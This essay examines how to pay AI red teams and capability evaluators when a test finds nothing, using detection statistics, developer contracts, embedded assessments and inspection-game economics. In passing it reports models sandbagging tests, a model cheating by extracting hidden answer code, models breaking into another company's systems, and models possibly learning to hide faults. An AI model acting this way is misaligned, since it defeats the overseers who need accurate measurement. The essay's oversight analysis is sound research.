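# Paying red teams and dangerous capability evaluators when success means finding nothing

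## What an empty test report can and cannot show

A red team is a group that an organisation hires or invites to attack its systems and find their weaknesses. The term comes from American war games, in which a red team played the enemy against a blue one. Computer security specialists adopted it for hackers who break into a client's network with the client's permission, and artificial intelligence developers borrowed it from them. These developers train their models, the large programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, and they add filters that block harmful questions or answers. An AI red team tries to get past these safeguards. It usually uses jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or staging a request so that the model answers what it should refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set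 of forbidden questions.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Refusals hide what the model can do, so testers sometimes work on a version without safeguards. In practice, this work overlaps with red-teaming. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted after a workshop on AI testing that people often use "red-teaming" loosely for both.

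A capability evaluation helps the buyer decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, and a red team supplies evidence on whether those safeguards work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes the usual order of work. A developer first tests whether a new model crosses some threshold of dangerous ability. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether they hold. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they decide about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Capability tests have lately become less reassuring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials, reports that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. More therefore depends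 on the safeguards and on the red teams that test them.

A finding, meaning a verified flaw or dangerous ability that a tester reports, is fairly easy to pay for because the buyer can reproduce it. An empty result, meaning a completed test that reports no finding, gives the buyer nothing to reproduce. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a critique of testing practice, asks, "what does it tell us if a red-team cannot find anything?" CSET's answer is that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. This is correct but too coarse for a buyer deciding what to pay, because some empty results are worth much more than others.

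### Why a tester finds nothing

A tester who spends a month on a model may find nothing for several reasons. The developer may have known the tester was coming and taken more care than it otherwise would have. This is deterrence, in which would-be violators commit fewer violations because they expect to be caught. Earlier testers may have found the model's flaws and the developer may have fixed them, which is depletion. The model may never have had a flaw to find, or it may have one that the tester missed.

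The prospect of an attack by outside testers may deter a developer from shipping a half-finished filter. It has no such effect on what a model can do in virology. If the model lacks that ability, that is because of how the developer trained it, and testers who take credit for its absence are claiming too much.

When a red team finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the flaws are gone or the team missed them. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A red team with just enough budget to break the older model would probably have found nothing in the newer one, and its client might well have concluded that the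 flaws were gone. As developers fix the easy flaws, the ones that remain are harder to find, so the same effort misses more of them.

When a test finds no dangerous capability, testing easier versions of the task can help show whether the capability is absent or the evaluators missed it. *Safety Cases* (2024), a proposal for how developers might argue that a system is safe, suggests this approach. If a model fails even a much simpler version, it has a margin of safety, so an empty result on the full task is believable. There is no such margin if the model completes every step except the last.

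For safeguards, the rough equivalent is the price of an attack. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across the four it tested. This empty result includes the search effort, which makes it far more useful to a buyer than "no jailbreak found" alone.

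### A careful tester and a careless one

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model has a particular serious flaw, and puts the chance at 10%. A careful search costs the tester $30,000 and finds the flaw 80% of the time if it is there. A careless search costs nothing extra and finds it 20% of the time. This 60-percentage-point difference is the detection gap. The buyer verifies every finding, so a tester can't get away with inventing one.

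Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 such contracts are for models that have the flaw. Careful testers find the flaw in 80 of those models and hand in 920 empty reports, of which 20 are wrong. Careless testers find it in only 20 and hand in 980 empty reports, of which 80 are wrong. The chance that a model with an empty report still has the flaw is therefore about 2% (20 in 920) after a careful search and about 8% (80 in 980) after a careless one.

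| | Careful tester | Careless tester |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the search | $30,000 | none |
| Chance of finding a flaw that is there | 80% | 20% |
| Empty reports, if 10% of models have the flaw | 92% | 98% |
| Chance that the flaw remains after an empty report | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Empty reports, if 1% of models have the flaw | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Chance that the flaw remains after an empty report | 0.2% | 0.8% |

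The remaining risk is about four times higher after a careless search than after a careful one, but an empty report gives the buyer little evidence of which search it bought. If the buyer starts out 50% confident that a tester is careful, one empty report should lower that confidence only to 48%. Lowering it to 20% takes 22 empty reports on 22 different models. If only 1% of models have the flaw, it takes about 230, and few buyers will ever place that many contracts with one firm. A single finding is much stronger evidence and raises the buyer's confidence from 50% to 80%, but even a careful tester produces one in only 8% of contracts. A tester who understands this has an obvious reason to skip the search and submit an empty report. How much a buyer must pay to prevent that depends on how rare flaws are and on the difference in detection rates between careful and careless testers.

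The developer's 10% starting guess is the least certain number in the example. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that have not yet happened, points out that different supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting advice, and recommends using whatever one knows. If the starting guess were 50%, an empty report would leave a 17% chance of a flaw after the careful search and 44% after the careless one. Given AISI's record, 10% would be unreasonably low for most models if the question were whether *any* universal jailbreak exists. It better suits a narrower question, such as whether an attacker with a modest budget could find one.

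### The rule of three

Statisticians can also interpret a zero without a starting guess. If *n* independent trials produce no event, they can say with 95% confidence that the event's rate is below about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

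In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths for the new keyhole operations, to use this rule. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3%.

Kaur (2026) applied the rule to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench is a widely used public set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model produces no harmful answer to any of them, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is useful evidence about common failures but not about rare ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, or about 30,000 if the model fails once in 10,000.

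All of this assumes independent trials, and good red-teaming deliberately violates that assumption. An expert studies each reply and adapts the next message to it. Kaur counts a hundred messages sent this way as one trial. A second trial would need a different operator, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. The rule of three is useless when *n* is one (the exact 95% bound after a single clean trial is 95%), so a red team that quotes 3/*n* with its message count as *n* greatly overstates its evidence. Fixed lists have a milder form of the same problem because many of their prompts paraphrase one another. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of roughly 150 independent ones.

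Attackers also adapt their prompts to the defence instead of drawing them at random from a list. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes defences that blocked almost everything in tests with fixed attacks, but that attackers beat more than 90% of the time once they adapted. The bound from the fixed test may have been correct for the prompts in that test, but it couldn't be used to estimate how often an attacker who had studied the defence would succeed.

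An adaptive campaign can still be good evidence if the buyer knows how often it succeeds when there is something to find. Kaur proposes measuring this with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and recording how often the procedure brings it out. In the running example, this would show whether the tester's detection rate is 80% or 20%, which the buyer cannot learn from the empty report. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report the resulting rate.

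### Elicitation

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions about any study that reports no harmful events: how many patients did the researchers follow and for how long, and how thorough were their methods of detection? The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. In capability testing, thoroughness depends mostly on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The model needs suitable tools, clear instructions, a way to keep track of a long task, several attempts and enough computing power.

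A model's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the largest budget. OpenAI advises calling such a score a lower bound, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR, a non-profit that tests models, in which better elicitation made much more difference on certain tasks than using a newer version of the model. If a tester runs 500 tasks with a poor setup and the model fails them all, the rule of three will give a reassuring bound that mainly reflects the setup.

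Models can also spoil the measurement by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. This looks a little like deterrence, since the test changes the model's behavior, but it counts as a miss because the ability is still there for someone to use later. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but OpenAI reports that in 52% of the samples the model's written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test. The Singapore document describes current tests across the field as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", and I see little in the elicitation results to soften that assessment.

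### Two routes to complacency

The careless tester in the example simply saves money. Real testers may start out careful and become less so as empty results accumulate. This can happen in two ways, which call for different remedies.

One reason testers may search less is lost income. When pay depends on findings, a tenfold drop in the number of flaws means a tenfold drop in expected earnings, while the careful search still costs $30,000. Cutting back is then an ordinary business decision, and different pay would change it. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides limited evidence on how quickly this happens. Red-teamers received base pay plus a bounty for successful attacks on three systems: a small OpenAI model, a hardened version of it, and the hardened version with an extra monitor on its output. The success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7% and then to 7.1%, but the average number of attempts per task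 went up, so the poorer odds did not make people give up. This is only slightly reassuring, because base pay cushioned them, each person attacked only ten combinations of system and task, and attempts may rise partly because someone who succeeds can stop. Months of unpaid searching would test their persistence more severely.

The other route is fading attention, which can happen without any financial motive. A tester on a full salary who wants to find the flaw can still get worse at noticing it when nearly everything on the screen is harmless. Experiments on rare targets have examined this risk directly. A flat fee protects a tester's income through a long run of empty results but does nothing to keep the tester alert.

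## How AI developers pay outside evaluators today

OpenAI offers every third-party assessor compensation that does not depend on the results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The compensation can be direct payment, credits for using OpenAI's models, or both. Some assessors decline it on principle.

Developers pay outside evaluators for several kinds of work, and an empty report is a problem for only some of them. Some assessors run their own tests of an ability such as hacking, and can find nothing. Others review OpenAI's methods. Before the company released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, its staff tried to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors commented on those experiments instead of repeating them, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest.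 OpenAI also asks biologists and other specialists to try a model on their own scenarios and score how much it would help a novice. These reviewers and specialists always have something to hand in, and the client can judge it by reading it, so a flat fee is fairly safe for their work but riskier for an open-ended search.

OpenAI gave a similar account to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveyed AI developers about their safety practices. It wrote that it had sometimes paid private consultants, but that payment "is not conditioned on the content of their findings". This answer concerns OpenAI's o3 model and is not evidence of how xAI or Zhipu AI, whose answers appear beside it in the published table, pay anyone. In the same survey, OpenAI said the longest continuous access it gave any outside evaluator before o3's release was between two and three weeks, with a cap on the number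 of queries. Such limits can matter as much as the fee, because a tester willing to search for two months can't do so if access ends after three weeks.

METR, the non-profit whose work on elicitation came up earlier, takes no fee. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. This funding can support a sizeable organisation. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Few evaluators could count on such support. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes philanthropic funding for the field as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead.

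METR does accept free access to models and large numbers of free tokens. Tokens have an advantage over cash because a tester who skips the search can keep the money it would have cost, whereas unspent tokens are not income. Free tokens also help because token budgets often limit elicitation, as AISI's hacking test showed. The advantage over cash is only partial, because METR also uses its tokens for research and engineering and would presumably miss them.

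An evaluator that charges nothing can still lose the access that developers give it. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and nine of them cover at least one OpenAI model, each in partnership with the developer. METR can test a public model without the developer's help, as it did with several Chinese models, but only the developer can grant early access or let METR see the model's reasoning.

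### Permission to publish

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, assessors may publish research from their work if they do so non-commercially, reveal nothing confidential and have OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs and the terms of the agreement. Readers of the resulting evaluation may therefore be unable to learn what OpenAI paid for it or how much searching the fee was supposed to cover.

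METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. It still warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and told them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

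This weakens the promise about pay, because publication is a large part of the reward for a non-profit that depends on donors and reputation. OpenAI's payment does not depend on the results, but its permission to publish could under a contract like this one. OpenAI also asks for time to fix findings before they are published, one of the principles for assessors reported in September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible when a flaw can still be exploited, but it also means that a report with no findings can be published sooner than one with findings.

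### The rule against paying for results

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, has turned the existing practice of paying evaluators regardless of what they find into a rule. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should accept no "payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". It also says that no leading AI company should own or govern them, or have other significant business with them, and that funding arrangements should leave them confident of keeping their funding after they reach unflattering conclusions.

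These conditions protect testers who find something but do much less about testers who find nothing because they barely looked. Only the demand that evaluators be open about their methods and access addresses this problem, and it depends on readers being able to recognise a superficial search from its description.

The forum had published a broader standard for evaluators, AEF-1, in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, attacks it for leaving out the rewards that matter most, since it does not check for pending job offers and cannot stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. In a satirical example, a company offers its evaluator a job at four times his salary while the evaluation is under way. The evaluator worries that a lukewarm report would lose him both the job and any future invitation, and writes a favourable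 one.

A fairly simple remedy for job offers is a waiting period before evaluators may join a company they have assessed. Future access is harder to address because, as long as developers invite evaluators voluntarily, they can stop inviting them regardless of any clause about payment. The forum's members also have an interest in these rules. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and it is also one of the evaluators that OpenAI now hosts.

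Anthropic, the developer of Claude, departed from the forum's conditions on 18 September 2026, the day the letter appeared. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, which looks very much like other significant business with Anthropic. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, though it conceded in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better and said that neither yet existed.

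### Evaluators inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, went to OpenAI to investigate how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They had planned two days on site but ended up with six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could fill gaps in their draft report.

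Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators will soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. Under the terms they propose, evaluators would keep editorial control of their reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and accept no pay that depends on the outcome and no significant other business from the developer. They might also have to wait before taking a job there or at a competitor. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

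The length of the assessment may matter more than any of this when evaluators find nothing. A fixed-length assessment is easy to budget for, but Charnock and colleagues warn that a hard deadline can discourage evaluators from following up unexpected results. They also describe a flexible version, which ends when the evaluators have completed a specified set of tests or answered each question to an agreed level of confidence. That comes closer to paying for thoroughness than anything in OpenAI's published terms, because a tester could not stop early and report that it had found nothing. Somebody would have to verify that the tests were run and were of good quality, and Charnock and colleagues expect disputes over when the evidence is sufficient.

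Their preferred option is a permanent presence with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would then catch changes that they miss in a three-week visit. But they would in effect be paid a salary to watch systems in which nothing alarming happens on most days, so the problem of fading attention fully applies to them.

OpenAI began a more modest version in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four partners: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

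Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but called the partners credible and the investigations valuable. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if it finds nothing, it can at least tell readers where it was unable to look.

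### What a fixed fee buys

A fixed fee gives testers no direct financial reason to misreport what they find. Testers paid per finding may report a harmless quirk as a flaw, and testers promised a bonus for a clean report may hide a real flaw. This is a good reason for the forum's rule, and any scheme that ties pay to results needs another way to keep testers honest.

However, the tester receives the same fee whether or not they search carefully. In the running example, a careful search costs the tester $30,000. With a $50,000 fee, a careful tester keeps $20,000 and a careless one keeps $50,000. If the buyer raises the fee to $500,000, the careless tester still comes out $30,000 ahead. A generous fee can help testers who already want to work carefully afford to do so, and they may be most of the people in this field, but it doesn't give other testers a reason to work carefully.

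A careful search may also reduce the tester's chance of further work. Suppose that a finding annoys the client enough to cut that chance by 20 percentage points. If 10% of models have the flaw, a careful search produces a finding in 8% of contracts and a careless one in 2%. Being careful therefore makes a finding six points more likely and lowers the chance of further work by 1.2 points (20% of six). If that work would bring in a profit of $50,000, the expected loss is $600, far less than the $30,000 cost of the search. The expected loss would equal that cost if the further work brought in a profit of $2.5 million.

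So for a small evaluator with little other business at stake, the greater danger is that it won't search hard enough. For a large firm that sells the developer other services, or buys from it on a large scale, the wish to keep the client happy can easily become the bigger problem. The Accenture arrangement clearly falls in this second group, whatever the integrity of the testers. The pressure to please the client also rises once a tester has found something, because a softened report then protects the full 20 points, worth $10,000 even to the small evaluator.

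The 20 points are an assumption, and for some clients the effect may run the other way. A developer that wants to fix a flaw before criminals discover it should rehire testers who find things. But a careful tester in this example finds something in only about one contract in 12, so it would build a reputation slowly. Donors may supply a motive that the client does not. METR's donors presumably want it to look hard for dangers, though they could also prefer alarming answers to dull ones. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's members draw on the same philanthropic money, much of it from donors worried about existential risk.

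### How often evaluations come up empty

Outside testers found many problems in 2026. AISI had already reported universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In March, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, and Anthropic fixed one within a day. Developers also offer prizes for jailbreaks, which suggests they expect some people to win.

Developers' own tests can miss real problems. Charnock and colleagues cite a reward-seeking model that Anthropic trained. The company's automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment in it, even though the model showed a strong propensity to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

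METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave qualified reassurance, but it would be hard to say that METR found nothing. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither number. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR also thinks that limited capability reduces the risk of catastrophe from current models more than alignment does, and that reassurance weakens as models improve. A buyer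 who paid per finding would have had to decide whether this was a finding about cheating, an empty result about dangerous capability, or a failed measurement.

Nobody can calculate a rate from cases like these. Charnock and colleagues suspect that developers who commission reviews at their own discretion may do so more readily when they expect favorable results, and some contracts let them withhold unfavorable ones. But a successful attack is more newsworthy than three weeks of testing without one. These biases work in opposite directions, and the public record doesn't show which is larger.

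Evaluators already report finding nothing on narrower questions. FAR.AI searched for cheap universal jailbreaks and found none in two leading models, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Developers rely on such results when deciding what to release, so it matters whether the tester looked properly. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. But if later models show far fewer such faults, METR expects it could become more worried, because the models may have learned to hide them.

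## Pay per finding and the inspection game

A buyer can give testers a reason to search by paying per finding, that is, only when a tester reports a flaw that the buyer can verify. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler made an early case for this kind of pay in law enforcement in 1974. They wrote that one way to motivate enforcers is to penalise malfeasance and signs of weak enforcement, while "the other, which we think is preferable, rewards success" (quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime*, 2021). Public enforcers normally drew a flat salary at the time, and Becker and Stigler analysed a scheme that would pay them out of offenders' fines. American governments had once used such rewards widely but had largely given them up by the late nineteenth century because they seemed to distort enforcement, according to *Fines as enforcers’ rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*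 (Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues, 2022).

Polinsky and Shavell (2001) point out in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* that Becker and Stigler, who were worried about bribery, also considered making enforcers post a bond that they would lose for misconduct. A bond is little use against a careless tester, though, unless somebody can show that the tester was careless, and a report with no findings doesn't show that.

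### The price of a careful search

Let *c* be the cost of taking care, *p* the chance that a flaw exists, *g* the detection gap and *b* the payment for a finding. Searching carefully raises the tester's chance of being paid by *p* × *g*, so on average it brings in an extra *b* × *p* × *g*. A tester who cares only about money will search carefully if this at least covers the cost:

*b* ≥ *c* / (*p* × *g*)

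In the running example, *c* is $30,000 and *g* is 60 percentage points, so the minimum payment is $50,000 divided by *p*.

| Chance that a flaw exists | Minimum payment per finding | How often a careful tester goes unpaid | Average payout per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100,000 | 60% | $40,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | 92% | $40,000 |
| 2% | $2.5 million | 98.4% | $40,000 |

The average payout stays the same because the payment per finding rises exactly as fast as findings become rarer. Of the $40,000, $30,000 covers the search. The other $10,000 is what a careless tester could expect to earn through lucky finds, and the buyer has to leave the careful tester at least as well off. A buyer with hundreds of contracts could easily budget for this.

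The tester is in a much worse position. Suppose a small firm takes on 50 contracts for models with a 2% chance of a flaw and searches all of them carefully. It spends $1.5 million and has a 45% chance of earning nothing. Few small firms could survive that, so in practice the buyer would have to offer more than $2.5 million to compensate for the risk. A large firm can spread the risk over many contracts and pay its staff a salary. But those employees keep their pay whether or not they search carefully, so the firm now has the buyer's original problem of making sure the search is careful.

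The value of *p* that matters in the formula is the tester's own estimate. If the buyer thinks the chance of a flaw is 10% and offers $500,000, but the tester thinks it is 2%, a careful search is worth only $6,000 to the tester and costs $30,000. Flaws that remain after several rounds of fixes also tend to be harder to find, which can raise the cost of the search and narrow the detection gap. Halving the gap doubles the necessary payment. If the cost of a careful search rose in proportion to AISI's 40-fold increase in the expert time needed for a jailbreak, the necessary payment would also rise 40-fold, even if flaws remained just as common.

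### Paying for false findings

The running example assumes that the buyer catches every invented finding. Polinsky and Shavell examined the case where an enforcer can frame the innocent and sometimes get away with it. If the authorities discover the framing with probability *q*, take back the reward and impose a fine *f*, framing is profitable on average whenever the reward exceeds *q* × *f* / (1 − *q*).

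Suppose a buyer catches 95% of invented findings. If the payment is $100,000, a penalty of about $5,300 makes invention unprofitable. If the payment is $2.5 million, the penalty has to be about $132,000. Polinsky and Shavell assume that an enforcer can't pay a fine larger than their wealth, and a two-person red team might well be unable to pay $132,000. Better verification helps more, because catching 99% of invented findings lowers the necessary penalty to about $25,000. That level of accuracy seems achievable for a jailbreak, which the buyer can run again. It is harder to achieve for a claim that a model's laboratory instructions would really help someone make a weapon.

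False findings also weaken deterrence. An innocent person who may be framed has less to lose by committing the offence, and a product team that expects a bad report whatever it does has less reason to fix its filter. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* finds that heavier penalties for wrongful arrest reduce false positives but increase crime, presumably because officers hold back. Where officers are barely accountable, however, greater accountability reduces both false positives and crime, because shoddy investigations had been undermining deterrence.

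If someone other than the developer pays the reward, cutting it makes the tester easier to bribe. A tester who would earn $50,000 from a regulator for a finding might accept $200,000 from the developer not to report it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the best reward is either the highest one that doesn't make framing worthwhile or the lowest one that prevents bribery, and these may be far apart.

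### When the other side responds

So far we have assumed that the chance of a flaw is fixed. But a product team that expects a careful search may build its safeguards more carefully, and a tester who expects well-made safeguards has less reason to search. Economists study this interaction with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect.

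Suppose a product team can save $100,000 by leaving a flaw in its filter, but loses $200,000, perhaps through a delayed release, if the tester finds it. The tester earns $500,000 for a finding, and the search costs and detection rates are as before. The average payoffs are then:

| | Tester searches carefully | Tester searches carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| Team leaves the flaw in | Team −$60,000, tester $370,000 | Team $60,000, tester $100,000 |
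| Team removes the flaw | Team $0, tester −$30,000 | Team $0, tester $0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the tester is sure to search carefully, the team removes the flaw. The tester then has no reason to search, so the team might as well leave the flaw in, which makes careful searching worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is mixed: each side chooses at random, with odds that neither can gain by changing. With many teams and testers, these odds can be the share of teams that leave flaws in and the share of testers who search carefully.

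For the tester to be indifferent, the extra income from care must equal its cost, so *b* × *p* × *g* = *c*. The rate of violations therefore settles at

*p* = *c* / (*b* × *g*)

which is 10% here. This is the earlier condition turned round: there, a given flaw rate determined the payment, and here the payment determines the flaw rate. The team is indifferent when its chance of being caught is 50%, because half of $200,000 equals the $100,000 it saves. The tester produces that chance by searching carefully half the time.

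Doubling the payment to $1 million cuts the flaw rate to 5%, and $5 million cuts it to 1%. No payment brings it to zero, because with no flaws left nobody would pay for a careful search. The tester's average profit stays at $10,000, since the larger payment arrives less often. The buyer's average bill also stays at $25,000 whatever the payment, so on paper the buyer gets fewer flaws for the same money.

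A harsher penalty can reduce careful inspections without reducing violations. If the team's loss doubles to $400,000, a 25% chance of being caught makes it indifferent. The tester then searches carefully only about 8% of the time, and the flaw rate stays at 10%. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) reports that results like this led Tsebelis in 1989 and Holler in 1992 to doubt that economics could give clear predictions about law enforcement. In this example, the paradox ends once the penalty passes $500,000, because even a careless tester's 20% chance of finding the flaw then deters the team.

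Inspections may deter developers from being careless about safeguards, but they don't deter dangerous capabilities in the same way. In many capability evaluations, the developer therefore doesn't adjust its behavior in response to inspection, as it would in an inspection game, and the buyer's payment affects only how well the evaluator searches.

### When the inspector moves first

In Andreozzi's version of the inspection game, the inspector commits to an inspection rate first, and the other player sees it before choosing whether to break the rule. This one change reverses the game's main result, so stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations.

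The running example shows how this can happen if the tester also dislikes flaws. Suppose a flaw left in the filter costs the tester $100,000 in reputation or peace of mind, whether or not the tester finds it. This would make no difference in the original game, where the tester can't influence what the team does, but a tester who commits first can influence the team. If the tester promises to search carefully slightly more than half the time, the team removes the flaw, at an average cost to the tester of $15,000. If the tester promises to do so slightly less than half the time, the team leaves the flaw in and the tester collects the payment about half the time.

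With a payment of $100,000, the second option loses the tester about $65,000 on average, so preventing the flaw is better. With a payment of $500,000, it brings a profit of about $135,000. As the payment rises, the tester eases off very slightly, but the team switches from never leaving the flaw in to always leaving it in at a payment of $200,000.

The order of moves determines whether the tester can affect the supply of flaws. When both sides move at once, the tester takes the flaw rate as given, so a higher payment is only a reason to search harder, and teams respond by leaving fewer flaws. A tester who moves first knows that a thorough search will put an end to the findings, and a higher payment increases the income the tester would lose.

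Few red teams would announce that they plan to be slightly too lenient, but an inspector may not need to announce it. A later paper, *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010), considers a single inspector who faces a stream of short-sighted would-be criminals over a long period. If the inspector is forward-looking, they do as well as one who could commit in advance. A red team that tests the same company for years, with methods the company's engineers come to know, is more like this inspector than like one who visits once. Such a team also builds up useful knowledge of the company's systems, which would be lost if it were replaced every time.

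### A floor under crime

An authority that pays for detections may be unable to push crime below a certain level, however much it spends. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) derived this limit for an authority that sees how many offenders its inspector catches, but not how hard the inspector works or how many people offend. Potential offenders in their model have a good idea of their chances of being caught.

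In their simplest example, the share of people who offend is 1 − *p*, where *p* now stands for the chance that the inspector catches an offender. Out of 100 people, a lax inspector who catches 20% of offenders faces 80 offenders and catches 16. A strict inspector who catches 80% faces only 20 offenders and also catches 16. The authority receives the same report from both, although the lax inspector misses 64 offenders and the strict one misses 4.

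Both inspectors make 16 detections, so they earn the same reward, but the lax one does less work. An inspector who cares only about money and effort will therefore choose the lax policy. Detections peak at 25, when the inspector catches half the offenders. For any stricter policy, a laxer one produces the same number of detections with less work, so the authority can't use a reward for detections to get the inspector to catch more than half the offenders. This means at least 50 of the 100 people offend.

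Doubling the fine doesn't help in this example. It deters more people at any given level of inspection, but detections now peak when the inspector catches only a quarter of offenders, so half of the people still offend. The floor on offending depends on how much people gain from the offence. For one family of distributions of these gains that Buechel and Muehlheusser examine, it ranges from 20% when most people gain little to 91% when most gain a lot.

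An inspector who strongly dislikes crime will go past the peak, but a bounty then has a perverse effect. The table applies their formula to two inspectors with the same monitoring cost (set at a quarter of the fine for catching everyone). One is indifferent to crime, and the other's dislike of it outweighs that cost.

| Payment per detection, as a multiple of the fine | Share who offend, indifferent inspector | Share who offend, motivated inspector |
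|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 44% |
| 5 | 52% | 49% |

A bounty improves an indifferent inspector's work but worsens a motivated inspector's, because it gives the motivated inspector a reason to let some crime happen. Detections rise with the payment in both cases, so an authority looking only at the statistics would think the scheme was succeeding. To get even stricter monitoring from some motivated inspectors, the authority would have to charge them for each detection. Motivated inspectors care about crime as much as before, so this problem is separate from the worry that money erodes their sense of duty.

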